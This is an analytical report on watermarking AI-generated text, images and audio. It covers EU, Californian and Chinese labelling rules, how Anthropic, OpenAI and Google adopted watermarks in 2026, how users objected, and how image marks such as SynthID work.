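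People reacted differently when a watermark attracted attention. After Anthropic disclosed Claude's watermark in August 2026, the business press reported that some customers were canceling their subscriptions, according to Nemecek and colleagues. OpenAI had not yet announced a watermark for ChatGPT, so Claude's users were in much the same situation as the 2023 survey described. The reports show that the risk of losing customers was real, but without a count of cancellations they can't show that the loss was anywhere near 30%.

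Google's decision also meant that OpenAI would no longer have been the only large developer to mark its text. Yet when OpenAI's staff discussed the watermark a few weeks later, they chose to study alternatives. Users could still move to other models that had no watermark, and a ChatGPT watermark that teachers could check would have exposed students in a way that Gemini's did not. If OpenAI had copied Google by marking its text and keeping the detector to itself, it would probably have lost few users, but it would have done almost nothing for the teachers who were asking for help.

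## What does the law now require?

On 21 July 2023, the day after OpenAI took down its text classifier, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to develop watermarks, provenance records or both for audio and visual content generated by their future public systems. They also promised tools to show whether a particular recording or picture came from one of those systems. The promises did not cover content that people could easily distinguish from reality, or the default voices of AI assistants.

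This commitment did not cover text, so OpenAI could hold back its text watermark for years without breaking the commitment. It also set no deadline or penalty. More companies joined later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for government guidance on watermarking, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The companies' promises remained in place because they had never depended on the order, but they were not legally enforceable. Binding requirements took effect in China in September 2025, and in the EU and California on 2 August 2026.

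### What Article 50 asks of a developer

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. Providers based elsewhere have the same duty if people use their system's output in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model is the provider of that chatbot. The company may rely on the model developer's watermark but remains responsible if the watermark doesn't meet the requirements.

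EU law requires providers to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, treats these as two separate duties in its July guidelines and says that a mark without a means of detecting it does not comply. Developers were previously free to decide on marking and detection separately, but one that now marked its text and kept the detection key entirely to itself would break the law.

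Content that a person and an AI made together also needs a mark. The guidelines exclude source code (including comments that form an integral part of it), messages that pass only between machines, a model's intermediate reasoning, and very short outputs such as image captions. These exclusions cover much of the text on which watermarks work worst.

The marks and detectors must together have four qualities:

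| Quality | What the Commission means by it |
|---|---|
| Effective | The detector finds the provider's marks, and people can use it to tell the provider's AI content from other content |
| Reliable | It identifies unaltered content accurately, across everything the system produces |
| Robust | It stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems, whatever kind of mark each uses |

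The law requires the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Without that qualification, robustness would be an impossible standard for text, since changing a quarter of the words hid most marked passages from OpenAI's detector. The European Commission treats feasibility as an objective test. A provider need not use a method that is still experimental, but it can't call an available method infeasible just because its own staff or budget is small. It also has to upgrade as better methods become established.

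The law requires the best mark that is reasonably available, and a mark can meet that standard even if a determined user can remove it. This weakens OpenAI's main objection in 2024, that people could easily get around a text watermark.

### The exemption for editing

Providers do not have to mark a system's output if the system only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter what the user supplied, or is authorized by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

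The guidelines give examples of what does and doesn't need a mark. Correcting grammar, lightly polishing style, transcribing and translating are exempt. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. Colorizing a black-and-white photograph is exempt, but removing a person from a picture in a way that changes its meaning is not.

EU law exempts translation from its marking requirement, so when a student has Claude translate a Polish essay, the provider may mark the translation but does not have to. A chatbot that can also write essays from scratch still qualifies for the exemption when it translates. To use the exemption, though, the provider would need software that could tell requests for translation from requests for new writing, and users often mix the two in one conversation. Marking everything is simpler, but it adds marks that the law does not require.

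Article 50 separately requires people and organizations that use AI professionally to visibly label deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. They must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility. A hidden watermark does not satisfy this duty. The duty does not cover personal use, so it does not require a student to disclose that AI wrote an essay.

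### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* explains. Providers do not have to mark anything their systems generated before 2 August.

A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Some Chinese news reports put the maximum for unmarked content at 7% of turnover, but 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*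 (2026) points out that the 7% maximum applies to practices the Act prohibits outright.

National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anyone who thinks a provider is breaking the rule can file a complaint.

Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office, which 凤凰网 describes as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, started work on 28 October 2026. It can inspect companies, order them to correct a violation or stop using a system, and impose fines. No fines under Article 50(2) had been reported by early December, when the duty had applied to older systems for only a few days. The EU's common technical standards for marking and detection were also unfinished, so an authority would have had to judge a provider's watermark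 without them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 does not specify a particular kind of mark. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, gives providers more detailed instructions. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

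Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signature is not conclusive proof of compliance. But the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to show compliance, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. They may also count following the Code in a signatory's favor when setting a fine. The Commission expects a provider that doesn't sign to compare its own measures with the Code's and explain how they comply, and warns that it may receive more requests for information.

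**Layers of marking.** Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an unnoticeable watermark, while plain text needs only the watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA's technology meets the description. Providers may also keep a searchable log of their system's output, but a log can't replace the marks. The first draft of the Code required logs or similar records "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields.

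Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. "Basic" is a fair description because OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of the 200-token passages in its psychology test.

Signatories must also try to preserve metadata they find on files users upload. They must forbid users from tampering with metadata marks, although developers of open-source systems need only advise against it. Signatories may not offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around the marks.

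A signatory must provide a detector for every kind of mark it uses, normally free of charge. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil society groups. If the general public may see the content, the signatory must let the public use the detector.

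Watermarks in plain text are the main exception. Detectors for them are less reliable and could mislead people, so a signatory may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including those same groups. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods are established. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which the means of detection must be available to people who may be exposed to the content. Signatories can point to the Commission's approval of the Code, but that approval would not bind a court that read Article 50 more strictly.

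By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check content without trying every company's detector. They can build a shared detector, adopt a common way for software to query different detectors, or add a public signal that shows which detector to use. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, but Freshfields reports that the final version made it one option among several.

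Signatories must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and regularly afterward. The tests must include content with and without the provider's marks, vary the content's length and subject, and measure errors. Signatories must then repeat the measurements after ordinary changes to the content, such as compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, and after deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark.

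However, the Code sets no maximum error rate, and each company uses its own benchmarks until there are recognized ones. Companies have to give authorities their compliance documents only in response to a reasoned request. The Code does not explicitly require them to publish their false positive rates, so a developer could follow the testing rules in full and still leave teachers without a figure for how often its detector wrongly flags a student.

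A signatory may withdraw a detector if it supplies a replacement that works at least as well and can still read the old marks. If it withdraws the detector without replacing it, for example because it is closing down, it must give the detector to the authorities. This would prevent a company from marking text for years and then leaving nobody able to check it. The rule would probably not have stopped OpenAI from taking down its 2023 classifier, because classifiers are optional under the Code, which requires only detectors that read marks. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider classifiers mature enough to meet the law's standards.

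### Who signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that signed. Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, the maker of the Grok chatbot and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, since the Code is still open for signature and a company may show compliance in other ways.

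Meta signed the marking Code even though it rejected a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models in 2025, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Grok's maker, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter of that earlier code, which also covered copyright. The marking Code's commitments are much narrower, which may have made them easier for Meta to accept.

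### California leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, to match the EU's timetable.

Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and give users the option of adding a visible one. Providers must also offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system created or altered a file, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires the tool to report any information about the file's origin that it finds in the content.

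The California AI Transparency Act's definition of a generative AI system includes those that write text, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio, so a developer can currently comply without watermarking text. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the requirements when the law took effect.

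The penalty under California's AI Transparency Act is $5,000 per violation for each day it continues. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the EU's maximum for a large company. From 1 January 2027, the Act will also put duties on large online platforms, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

### China relies on labels and platforms

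China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require labels that people can see or hear. A provider must add one to any AI content that could confuse or mislead the public, including text from services that imitate human conversation or writing. The label on a text can be a few words or a symbol at the beginning, middle or end.

Providers must also put a hidden label in each file's metadata, stating that the content is AI-generated and identifying the provider. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Text pasted from a chat window therefore loses its hidden label, and the visible one is easy to delete, although the rules forbid people to remove labels maliciously. Providers may give users a copy without the visible label if they ask for one and accept responsibility for labeling it, but must keep a record for at least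 six months.

The Measures require online platforms to check whether uploaded content is AI-generated, but do not require developers to offer the public a detector. If a platform finds a hidden label in an uploaded file, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI was involved, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated content. The EU, by contrast, only encourages platforms to preserve developers' marks and make them identifiable.

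China's internet regulator began pressing companies on labeling before the Measures took effect, as part of a campaign against AI misuse that it launched in April 2025.

The table sets out what each set of rules requires and for which media.

| Rules | Machine-readable mark | Detector | Visible or audible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023, voluntary) | Audio and visual content | Audio and visual content | Not required |
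| EU, Article 50 | Text, images, audio and video | The same media, though the Code lets providers limit text detectors to verified experts | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest, labeled by the professional user |
| California | Images, video and audio | Free public tool for images, video and audio | Provider must offer it as an option for images, video and audio |
| China | Metadata in files of all media, including text | No public detector required; platforms check uploads | Text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public |

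## How did developers respond when text marking became compulsory?

Before Article 50 took effect in August 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI watermarked the text its chatbot wrote. Anthropic responded by marking Claude's text everywhere, while OpenAI marked ChatGPT's text only in the EU.

### Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide

Around 10 August, Anthropic announced on a help center page that every Claude model it launched on or after 2 August would mark its text. Anthropic didn't make a product announcement, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg took this as a sign that the company saw the watermark as compliance rather than a new feature. The page didn't explain how the watermark worked, so users had to guess. Gruber (2026) at first supposed, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, that Anthropic would insert invisible characters in the text.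 Anthropic published a fuller explanation on 14 August.

The mark applies in Claude's apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, and when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In August, the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argued that the policy was narrower than news coverage suggested. Anthropic added the mark to older models later, and by early December it listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3 from 2024. The EU's deadline for older systems was 2 December.

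Anthropic gives users no switch to turn the watermark off, but on six of the older models a developer could weaken or lose it by changing one setting, perhaps without meaning to. Developers who use a model through an API can often change its temperature and two other sampling settings, top_k and top_p, which exclude unlikely tokens. Anthropic warns that text from these six models may not reliably carry the watermark if any of the three settings differs from its default.

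Anthropic marks text outside the EU, saying it doesn't yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". The difficulty is clear for the API, because Article 50 also covers output used in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and Anthropic can't know where its business customers' readers live. For example, an American company might use Claude to write a newsletter for subscribers in Berlin. The explanation is less convincing for Claude's own app, where Anthropic could use the user's location to decide whether to mark text and accept some mistakes.

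### OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU

In August, OpenAI said it planned to "expand provenance signals to all modalities including text", according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), but it gave no date or method. It announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. API customers could turn it on at once, and OpenAI said marking would reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. On 6 November, Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, could not confirm that marking had reached any individual users.

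Whether an API marks text by default affects companies that build products on someone else's model. A Spanish company that runs a chatbot on OpenAI's API has to turn the watermark on or mark its text another way, because the company is the chatbot's provider under EU law. If it uses a recent Claude model instead, the text is already marked, but Anthropic still tells such customers to assess their own duties under Article 50.

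| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Worldwide | EU for ChatGPT and Codex; any country for API customers |
| Default | On, with no off switch | On for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; off in the API |
| Products | Claude's apps, Claude Code, the API and three cloud partners | ChatGPT, Codex and selected models in the API |
| Older models | Marking extended in stages, back to Claude Opus 3 | API option covers selected models; no model-by-model schedule in the announcement's reported terms |
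| Stated reason | The EU AI Act, and no durable way to limit marking to one region | The EU AI Act, with a "phased approach" because the technology is at an early stage |

### Google and the other signatories

Google had watermarked text from the Gemini app since 2024, but its documentation mentioned text watermarks only for the app and website, so developers who used Gemini through its API couldn't tell whether their text was marked. The maker of a small game in the EU asked on Google's developer forum, in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* Gemini wrote the game's scenes, so the developer had to mark them or show that Google already did.

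Someone who appeared to be a Google employee first replied that API text had no watermark and that Google did not plan to add one. After checking with colleagues, the same person posted a correction saying that the text did have a SynthID watermark, as did text from two other Google tools for developers. Other developers, including the provider of a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain, then asked when marking had begun and how anyone could check it. They were later told that Google does not publish start dates for each model and that no public tool can test text from its hosted models.

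These developers wanted the watermark that many Claude users objected to, because it would save them from building their own. But the Commission's guidelines require a means of detection as well as a mark, and the forum's answer gave the developers no way to test for either. The exchange is also good evidence that a text watermark is hard to notice, since paying customers did not know whether they were receiving one and the person answering them initially gave the wrong answer.

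Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to watermarking plain text of 200 tokens or more, but signing doesn't show which of their products already do this. Mistral published its own watermarking method on 2 December, the day the transition period ended, though that doesn't mean its products use it. Microsoft's cloud customers already receive marked text if they choose Claude.

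The maker of Grok and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. Hamamoto looked for a help page describing a text watermark in Grok and found none, but says the company might mark text in another way or introduce a watermark later. China's rules encourage watermarks but don't require them, so DeepSeek and Alibaba can comply in China without one.

### Models that anyone can download

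DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral have published the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A developer can't force a downloaded model to watermark its text as Claude does, because the sampler adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model chooses the sampler.

Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text lets people who run their own models add a watermark as an extra step in generating text. If they leave the step out, the model writes just as well and the text has no watermark.

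If a developer published one secret key along with the weights, anyone could use it to forge the mark or to check whether their edits had removed it. In Google's open-source version, each operator manages their own keys instead. This keeps the keys secret, but a detector with one operator's key can't read another operator's marks.

A developer could also try to build the watermark into the weights by training the model on marked text until it imitated the pattern, whichever sampler was used. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, which may weaken the pattern. Hamamoto concludes that developers have no practical way to force a watermark onto a model someone else has downloaded, and reports that the researchers who developed SynthID-Text accept this limit.

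EU law still applies to a company that offers the public a chatbot built on downloaded weights. It is of little help against a student who runs the same model on a laptop, because there is no service for a regulator to inspect.

### What Claude's users objected to

Many complaints concerned text that people had written themselves. Axios noted that communications staff who used Claude to tidy or translate their own press release could end up with an AI signature on it. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, canceled his subscription to Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month, because he feared that the mark would remain even when Claude had only checked spelling, translated a passage or corrected academic citations. He worried that this could cause trouble in places with strict rules on AI. Business Insider interviewed him and three others who said they had canceled, as retold in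 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Some disliked a lasting mark on their work or feared that clients would discover it in their programming projects.

Masnick (2026) raised a broader objection in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A mark that shows only that someone used AI does not distinguish people who use it to deceive from non-native English speakers and some disabled people, who may have good reasons to use it. OpenAI had raised a similar concern about stigma in 2024. Gruber considered it unacceptable for a tool to give up even an "iota" of clarity or quality in its writing to hide clues about where the text came from.

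Anthropic replied that the watermark has no practical effect on quality. It also said that the watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organization or a conversation, and that other major developers would soon mark their text too.

Anthropic's answer on proofreading was that the watermark can only affect words that Claude chooses. When Claude returns a corrected essay, it generates the whole text again, but at most points the right next word is the one in the user's draft, so the watermark key can influence almost none of the words.

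The green-list test gives a rough idea of how much this matters, although Claude uses a different method. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and 60% are green where the watermark can act. If Claude translates an essay into 500 tokens of English and the watermark can act on all of them, about 300 will be green, 50 more than expected by chance. The *z* score is about 4.5, which would be very strong evidence of a watermark. If Claude only corrects 15 tokens in a 500-token essay, there will be about 1.5 extra green tokens on average and *z* will be about 0.1, which is indistinguishable from chance.

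Anthropic's reply is persuasive for light proofreading, but it doesn't help people who use Claude to translate, since Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark. It also doesn't help programmers whose clients forbid AI, because they worry that a detector will correctly flag their code. Anthropic could only partly reassure them by saying that code usually holds less of the watermark than prose.

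### Does Anthropic mark more than the law requires?

*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) argues that Anthropic marks text the Act exempts. Article 50 exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic watermarks everything a supported model writes, including what Stan calls "exactly the content the law was written to leave alone". Stan attributes this to the watermark's design. It works at the level of the model, so it can't treat a request to fix a comma differently from a request for an essay.

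The argument is correct about the scope of Anthropic's policy, but grammar correction is a weak example because so little of the watermark would be detectable. Translation is a better example because the Commission's guidelines exempt it and every word of Claude's translation can carry the mark. The guidelines also exclude comments that form an integral part of source code, while Anthropic says that the watermark can appear in comments. Anthropic goes furthest beyond the EU's requirements by marking text for users who have no connection with the EU. Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) says the marking applies "whether or not the user is anywhere near Brussels".

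Marking everything is legal, since the exemptions are optional. It also stops users from avoiding the watermark by mislabelling their requests. If Claude marked only some kinds of request, users could get a new essay unmarked by calling it a correction.

Stan also contrasts the marked email with an article written entirely by AI, which a publisher may print without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it. This comparison mixes the publisher's duty to label with the AI provider's duty to mark. If Claude wrote both, the article would contain far more of the watermark than the proofread email.

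### Did users leave?

Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported a "noticeable wave" of canceled subscriptions, but the evidence in the Business Insider report was more modest. Dozens of people had posted on X that week that they had canceled because of the watermark, and some of those interviewed confirmed it. Anthropic told Business Insider it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement.

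Both accounts could be true, because a few dozen cancellations would make no visible difference to a service with very many subscribers. Anthropic's statement is the only one based on complete records, but the company had an interest in playing down the reaction and gave no numbers. The statement also covered only the first few days, which was too early to include people who waited for their subscription to run out or for a competitor's next model.

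Most of the people who left that week were probably reacting to the announcement rather than to anything they had noticed in Claude's writing. According to news reports, marking began on 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic still wrote that "future Claude models" would generate watermarked text.

Revenue estimates do not show whether the news led customers to cancel. 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* ("A wave of cancellations?", 2026), a Taiwanese financial news report, cites an outside estimate that Claude Code was earning about $15.1 billion a year as of 10 August. Revenue growth had slowed to 5.2%, from more than 600% earlier in the year. But the estimate ends on about the day the news broke, so the slowdown can't have been a response to it.

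Later figures would also be hard to interpret. By September, users were complaining about usage limits, Anthropic's restrictions on outside agents such as OpenClaw, and Claude's lack of image and video generation, which its competitors offered, according to InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026). Someone who left that month might have had several of these reasons. Revenue could even grow while individual subscribers left, if business customers spent enough to make up for them.

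The companies' own records could provide much better tests. While Anthropic was adding the watermark to its older models, some Claude models had it and others didn't. If users cared about the mark, some should have moved to the unmarked models and returned once those had it too. OpenAI's records would allow an even clearer comparison because it marks text only in some regions. If the watermark drives people away, ChatGPT cancellations should have risen more in the EU after marking began there than in similar countries where OpenAI doesn't mark text. Even this comparison would measure only the effect on people who had heard about the watermark.

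Until there is evidence of this kind, the 2026 reaction can't confirm or refute the 2023 survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and rival products didn't. The reaction shows that some paying customers acted on the objection, but not what share did.

### How much of the change did the law cause?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the EU AI Act as their reason for marking text, and the timing supports that explanation. Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, but Anthropic adopted a version of it only when the Act took effect. OpenAI had a working text watermark by August 2024 but announced one for ChatGPT two years later, two months before the deadline for older systems. OpenAI cited its commitments under the Code when it first told users that it would mark more kinds of output.

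OpenAI's regional limit is the best evidence that the law prompted text marking, because it shows what the same company did with the same technology where no rule applied. OpenAI did not extend ChatGPT's watermark to the United States, where no federal law requires text watermarks and California's law doesn't cover text. If OpenAI had come to believe that marking text was worthwhile in itself, it would have had little reason to limit the watermark to the EU.

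OpenAI may later extend ChatGPT's watermark beyond the EU. It describes its approach as phased, and The Verge reported that the watermark was for EU users only "at first", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). If OpenAI later marks text in countries that don't require it, that would suggest the law explains why it started in 2026 but wasn't the only reason it was willing to. OpenAI also offered the watermark to API customers everywhere, but this carried little commercial risk because customers could leave it off.

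Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it cannot reliably limit where the mark applies, which suggests that the global reach does not reflect greater enthusiasm for watermarks. It also says that it will keep evaluating other approaches.

Better technology is a possible rival explanation. OpenAI says that textGrain performed at least as well as SynthID-Text and other methods in its tests, and a watermark that preserves quality is easier to put into a product. But better technology would have been just as useful in New York as in Paris. It also hadn't resolved OpenAI's main objection from 2024, that people could easily remove the mark. Hamamoto cites a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues which proves that, under natural assumptions, no watermark can withstand every determined attempt to remove it. Better technology probably made compliance easier without being the reason for it.

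Another possibility is that each company was willing to mark its text once its competitors did. Anthropic told its users that watermarking "won't be specific to Claude", which made leaving for another chatbot less attractive. The Act is partly responsible for this too, because it gave competitors a common deadline as well as the threat of a fine, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. But by October, Anthropic was marking text worldwide and Google had been watermarking Gemini's for more than two years, yet OpenAI still confined ChatGPT's mark to the EU, so competitors' marking was not enough by itself to persuade OpenAI to go further.

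Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have watermarked their chatbots' text in 2026 without the Act. But Google marked text from the Gemini app two years before it had to. The Act may still have led Google to extend the watermark to its API, but Google doesn't publish when marking began for each model, so outsiders can't tell whether it extended the watermark before or after the Act required it.

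## Why were image and audio tools released sooner?

OpenAI began marking its images in early 2024 even though people could easily remove the marks, so ease of removal can't fully explain why it held back its text watermark. Part of the difference is technical, because images and audio have more room for a hidden signal than text does. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image has about three million color values, and software can shift all of them slightly without anyone noticing. A second of CD-quality sound has 44,100 samples per channel. A 200-token passage has at most 200 places to hide a signal, and every change means a different word.

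The formula for the green-list test shows how much the amount of data matters. For a *z* score of 4, about 64% of the tokens in a 200-token passage must be green, when chance alone would give 50%. A watermark that used the same test on three million independent color values would need only about 50.1% for the same score. Real image watermarks don't count this way, and neighboring pixels are far from independent, but the extra data lets a watermark survive cropping and compression.

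There was also more public pressure over fake pictures and voices than over text. The White House commitments of 2023 covered only audio and visual content. In its case study, OpenAI says it wanted to reduce disinformation, sexual content involving minors and hateful imagery, and to match or exceed what "industry partners" had promised. Competition therefore encouraged OpenAI to release a tool for pictures, whereas with text it feared losing users to chatbots that didn't mark their output.

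The evidence that image users object less is indirect. A student can be punished for an AI essay, while most people who post an AI picture risk nothing. But users do seem to dislike marks that other people can see. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) found visible marks on pictures from nine of 50 image generators, and five of the nine let users remove them, either through a setting or by paying. Companies could hardly charge to remove marks that customers didn't mind. Invisible marks gave users less to object to, especially as social media platforms often failed to label the pictures that carried them.

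### How SynthID marks a picture

Google DeepMind's watermark works on a finished picture, whichever model generated it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, call the network that adds the mark the encoder, *f*, and the one that looks for it the decoder, *g*. Training adjusts both networks to

minimize the average of ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

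Here *x* is a picture, τ is a random alteration such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes the decoder for missing the mark in an altered picture, and the second penalizes it for finding a mark where there is none. The distance *d* measures how different two pictures look to a person, and ε caps it. Raising the cap would make the mark easier for the decoder to detect but also easier for people to see.

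After training, the engineers set the decoder's cutoff to reach a chosen false positive rate. They aim for far below 1% because a detector for the whole internet checks so many pictures. Even at 0.1%, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million.

The team tested whether people could see the mark. Staff compared marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters saw only one version and looked for flaws. Plain logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs were the hardest to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some content unmarked can improve the system's overall performance.

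Google also compared SynthID-O, a version it offers to partners, with other published methods. At a false positive rate of 0.1% for each detector, SynthID-O missed the fewest marked pictures on average across many kinds of alteration. However, Google was testing its own product, and a good average doesn't rule out a single alteration that defeats the mark. The test also covered ordinary changes rather than deliberate attacks. According to the paper, perfect security is impossible, so the team tried to make important attacks difficult and expensive.

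### OpenAI moves from a classifier to marks

In early 2023, OpenAI began seriously discussing how to identify its images. According to its case study, it considered metadata and watermarks but found both too easy to evade, so it built a classifier to recognize DALL·E 3 images, which it announced in October 2023. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression.

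OpenAI reported in May 2024, when it invited researchers to apply for access, that the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. These figures are much better than the 2023 text classifier's, but many of the image classifier's flags could still be wrong where DALL·E images were rare. If a newsroom checked 10,000 pictures, 100 of them from DALL·E 3 and the rest photographs, the classifier would catch about 98 of the 100 and could wrongly flag up to about 50 photographs, so as few as two thirds of its flags might be right.

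OpenAI limited access partly because it worried that people would trust the tool too much, as with its text classifier. The case study acknowledges the drawback that a classifier, unlike metadata, gives the public nothing to inspect.

In May 2026, OpenAI added the SynthID watermark to its images and opened a public page for checking them. The page checks for OpenAI's credentials and watermarks instead of guessing from how the picture looks. In July, the company extended both the watermark and the page to audio, and let other companies' software run the checks automatically. OpenAI says a positive result shows that its tools generated or exported the file, but not who made it or whether what it depicts is true.

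Switching from a classifier to marks probably made a public release easier to defend, because a photograph that has never been through OpenAI's tools should almost never carry OpenAI's mark. But if an OpenAI picture has lost its marks, the page can miss it, whereas the classifier might have caught it.

### Why use a competitor's watermark?

OpenAI's announcement says that a watermark can preserve a signal when metadata is lost, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI chose Google's watermark. Nvidia and Kakao have also chosen it, and Simons reports that Google says its detector will "soon" read marks from Apple too.

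Google made its SynthID watermark easy to share across image models by adding it after an image is generated. A method built into one model would have to be adapted for every other model, and someone checking a picture might need a different detector for each. SynthID's mark can also carry a short message, called a payload, that distinguishes one service's pictures from another's. Gowal and colleagues expect social networks and search engines to check most of what people share, so that detection runs orders of magnitude more often than marking. A platform with billions of uploads has good reason to prefer one detector to several, so somebody is more likely to look for a company's mark if the company joins a common system.

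The EU's Code of Practice added another reason, since it calls for images to carry a watermark as well as metadata. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance for business customers describes its marks as "easy to carry-forward, without additional investment", so the watermark also helps OpenAI sell its models to companies with their own legal duties. Developing an equally robust mark would have taken years and brought little commercial advantage, since few customers would choose an image generator for its watermark.

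However, sharing SynthID makes OpenAI and the others dependent on a competitor's technology. A technique that reliably removed SynthID could affect all of them at once, and OpenAI would then have only its credentials to identify its content. Attackers would also have more reason to develop such a technique than one that worked on only one company's watermark.

### Meta renames its label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran into a different problem when it began showing people what the marks contained. In February 2024, its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had recommended that Meta label misleading altered media rather than remove it. The recommendation came from a case about a clip of President Biden that someone had edited, without AI, to suggest he had behaved inappropriately toward his granddaughter.

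In May 2024, Meta began labeling content "Made with AI" when a user disclosed AI use or Meta's software found standard signals in a file. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* says the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. The Verge reports that photographers complained about pictures they had edited in Photoshop, which attaches content credentials automatically.

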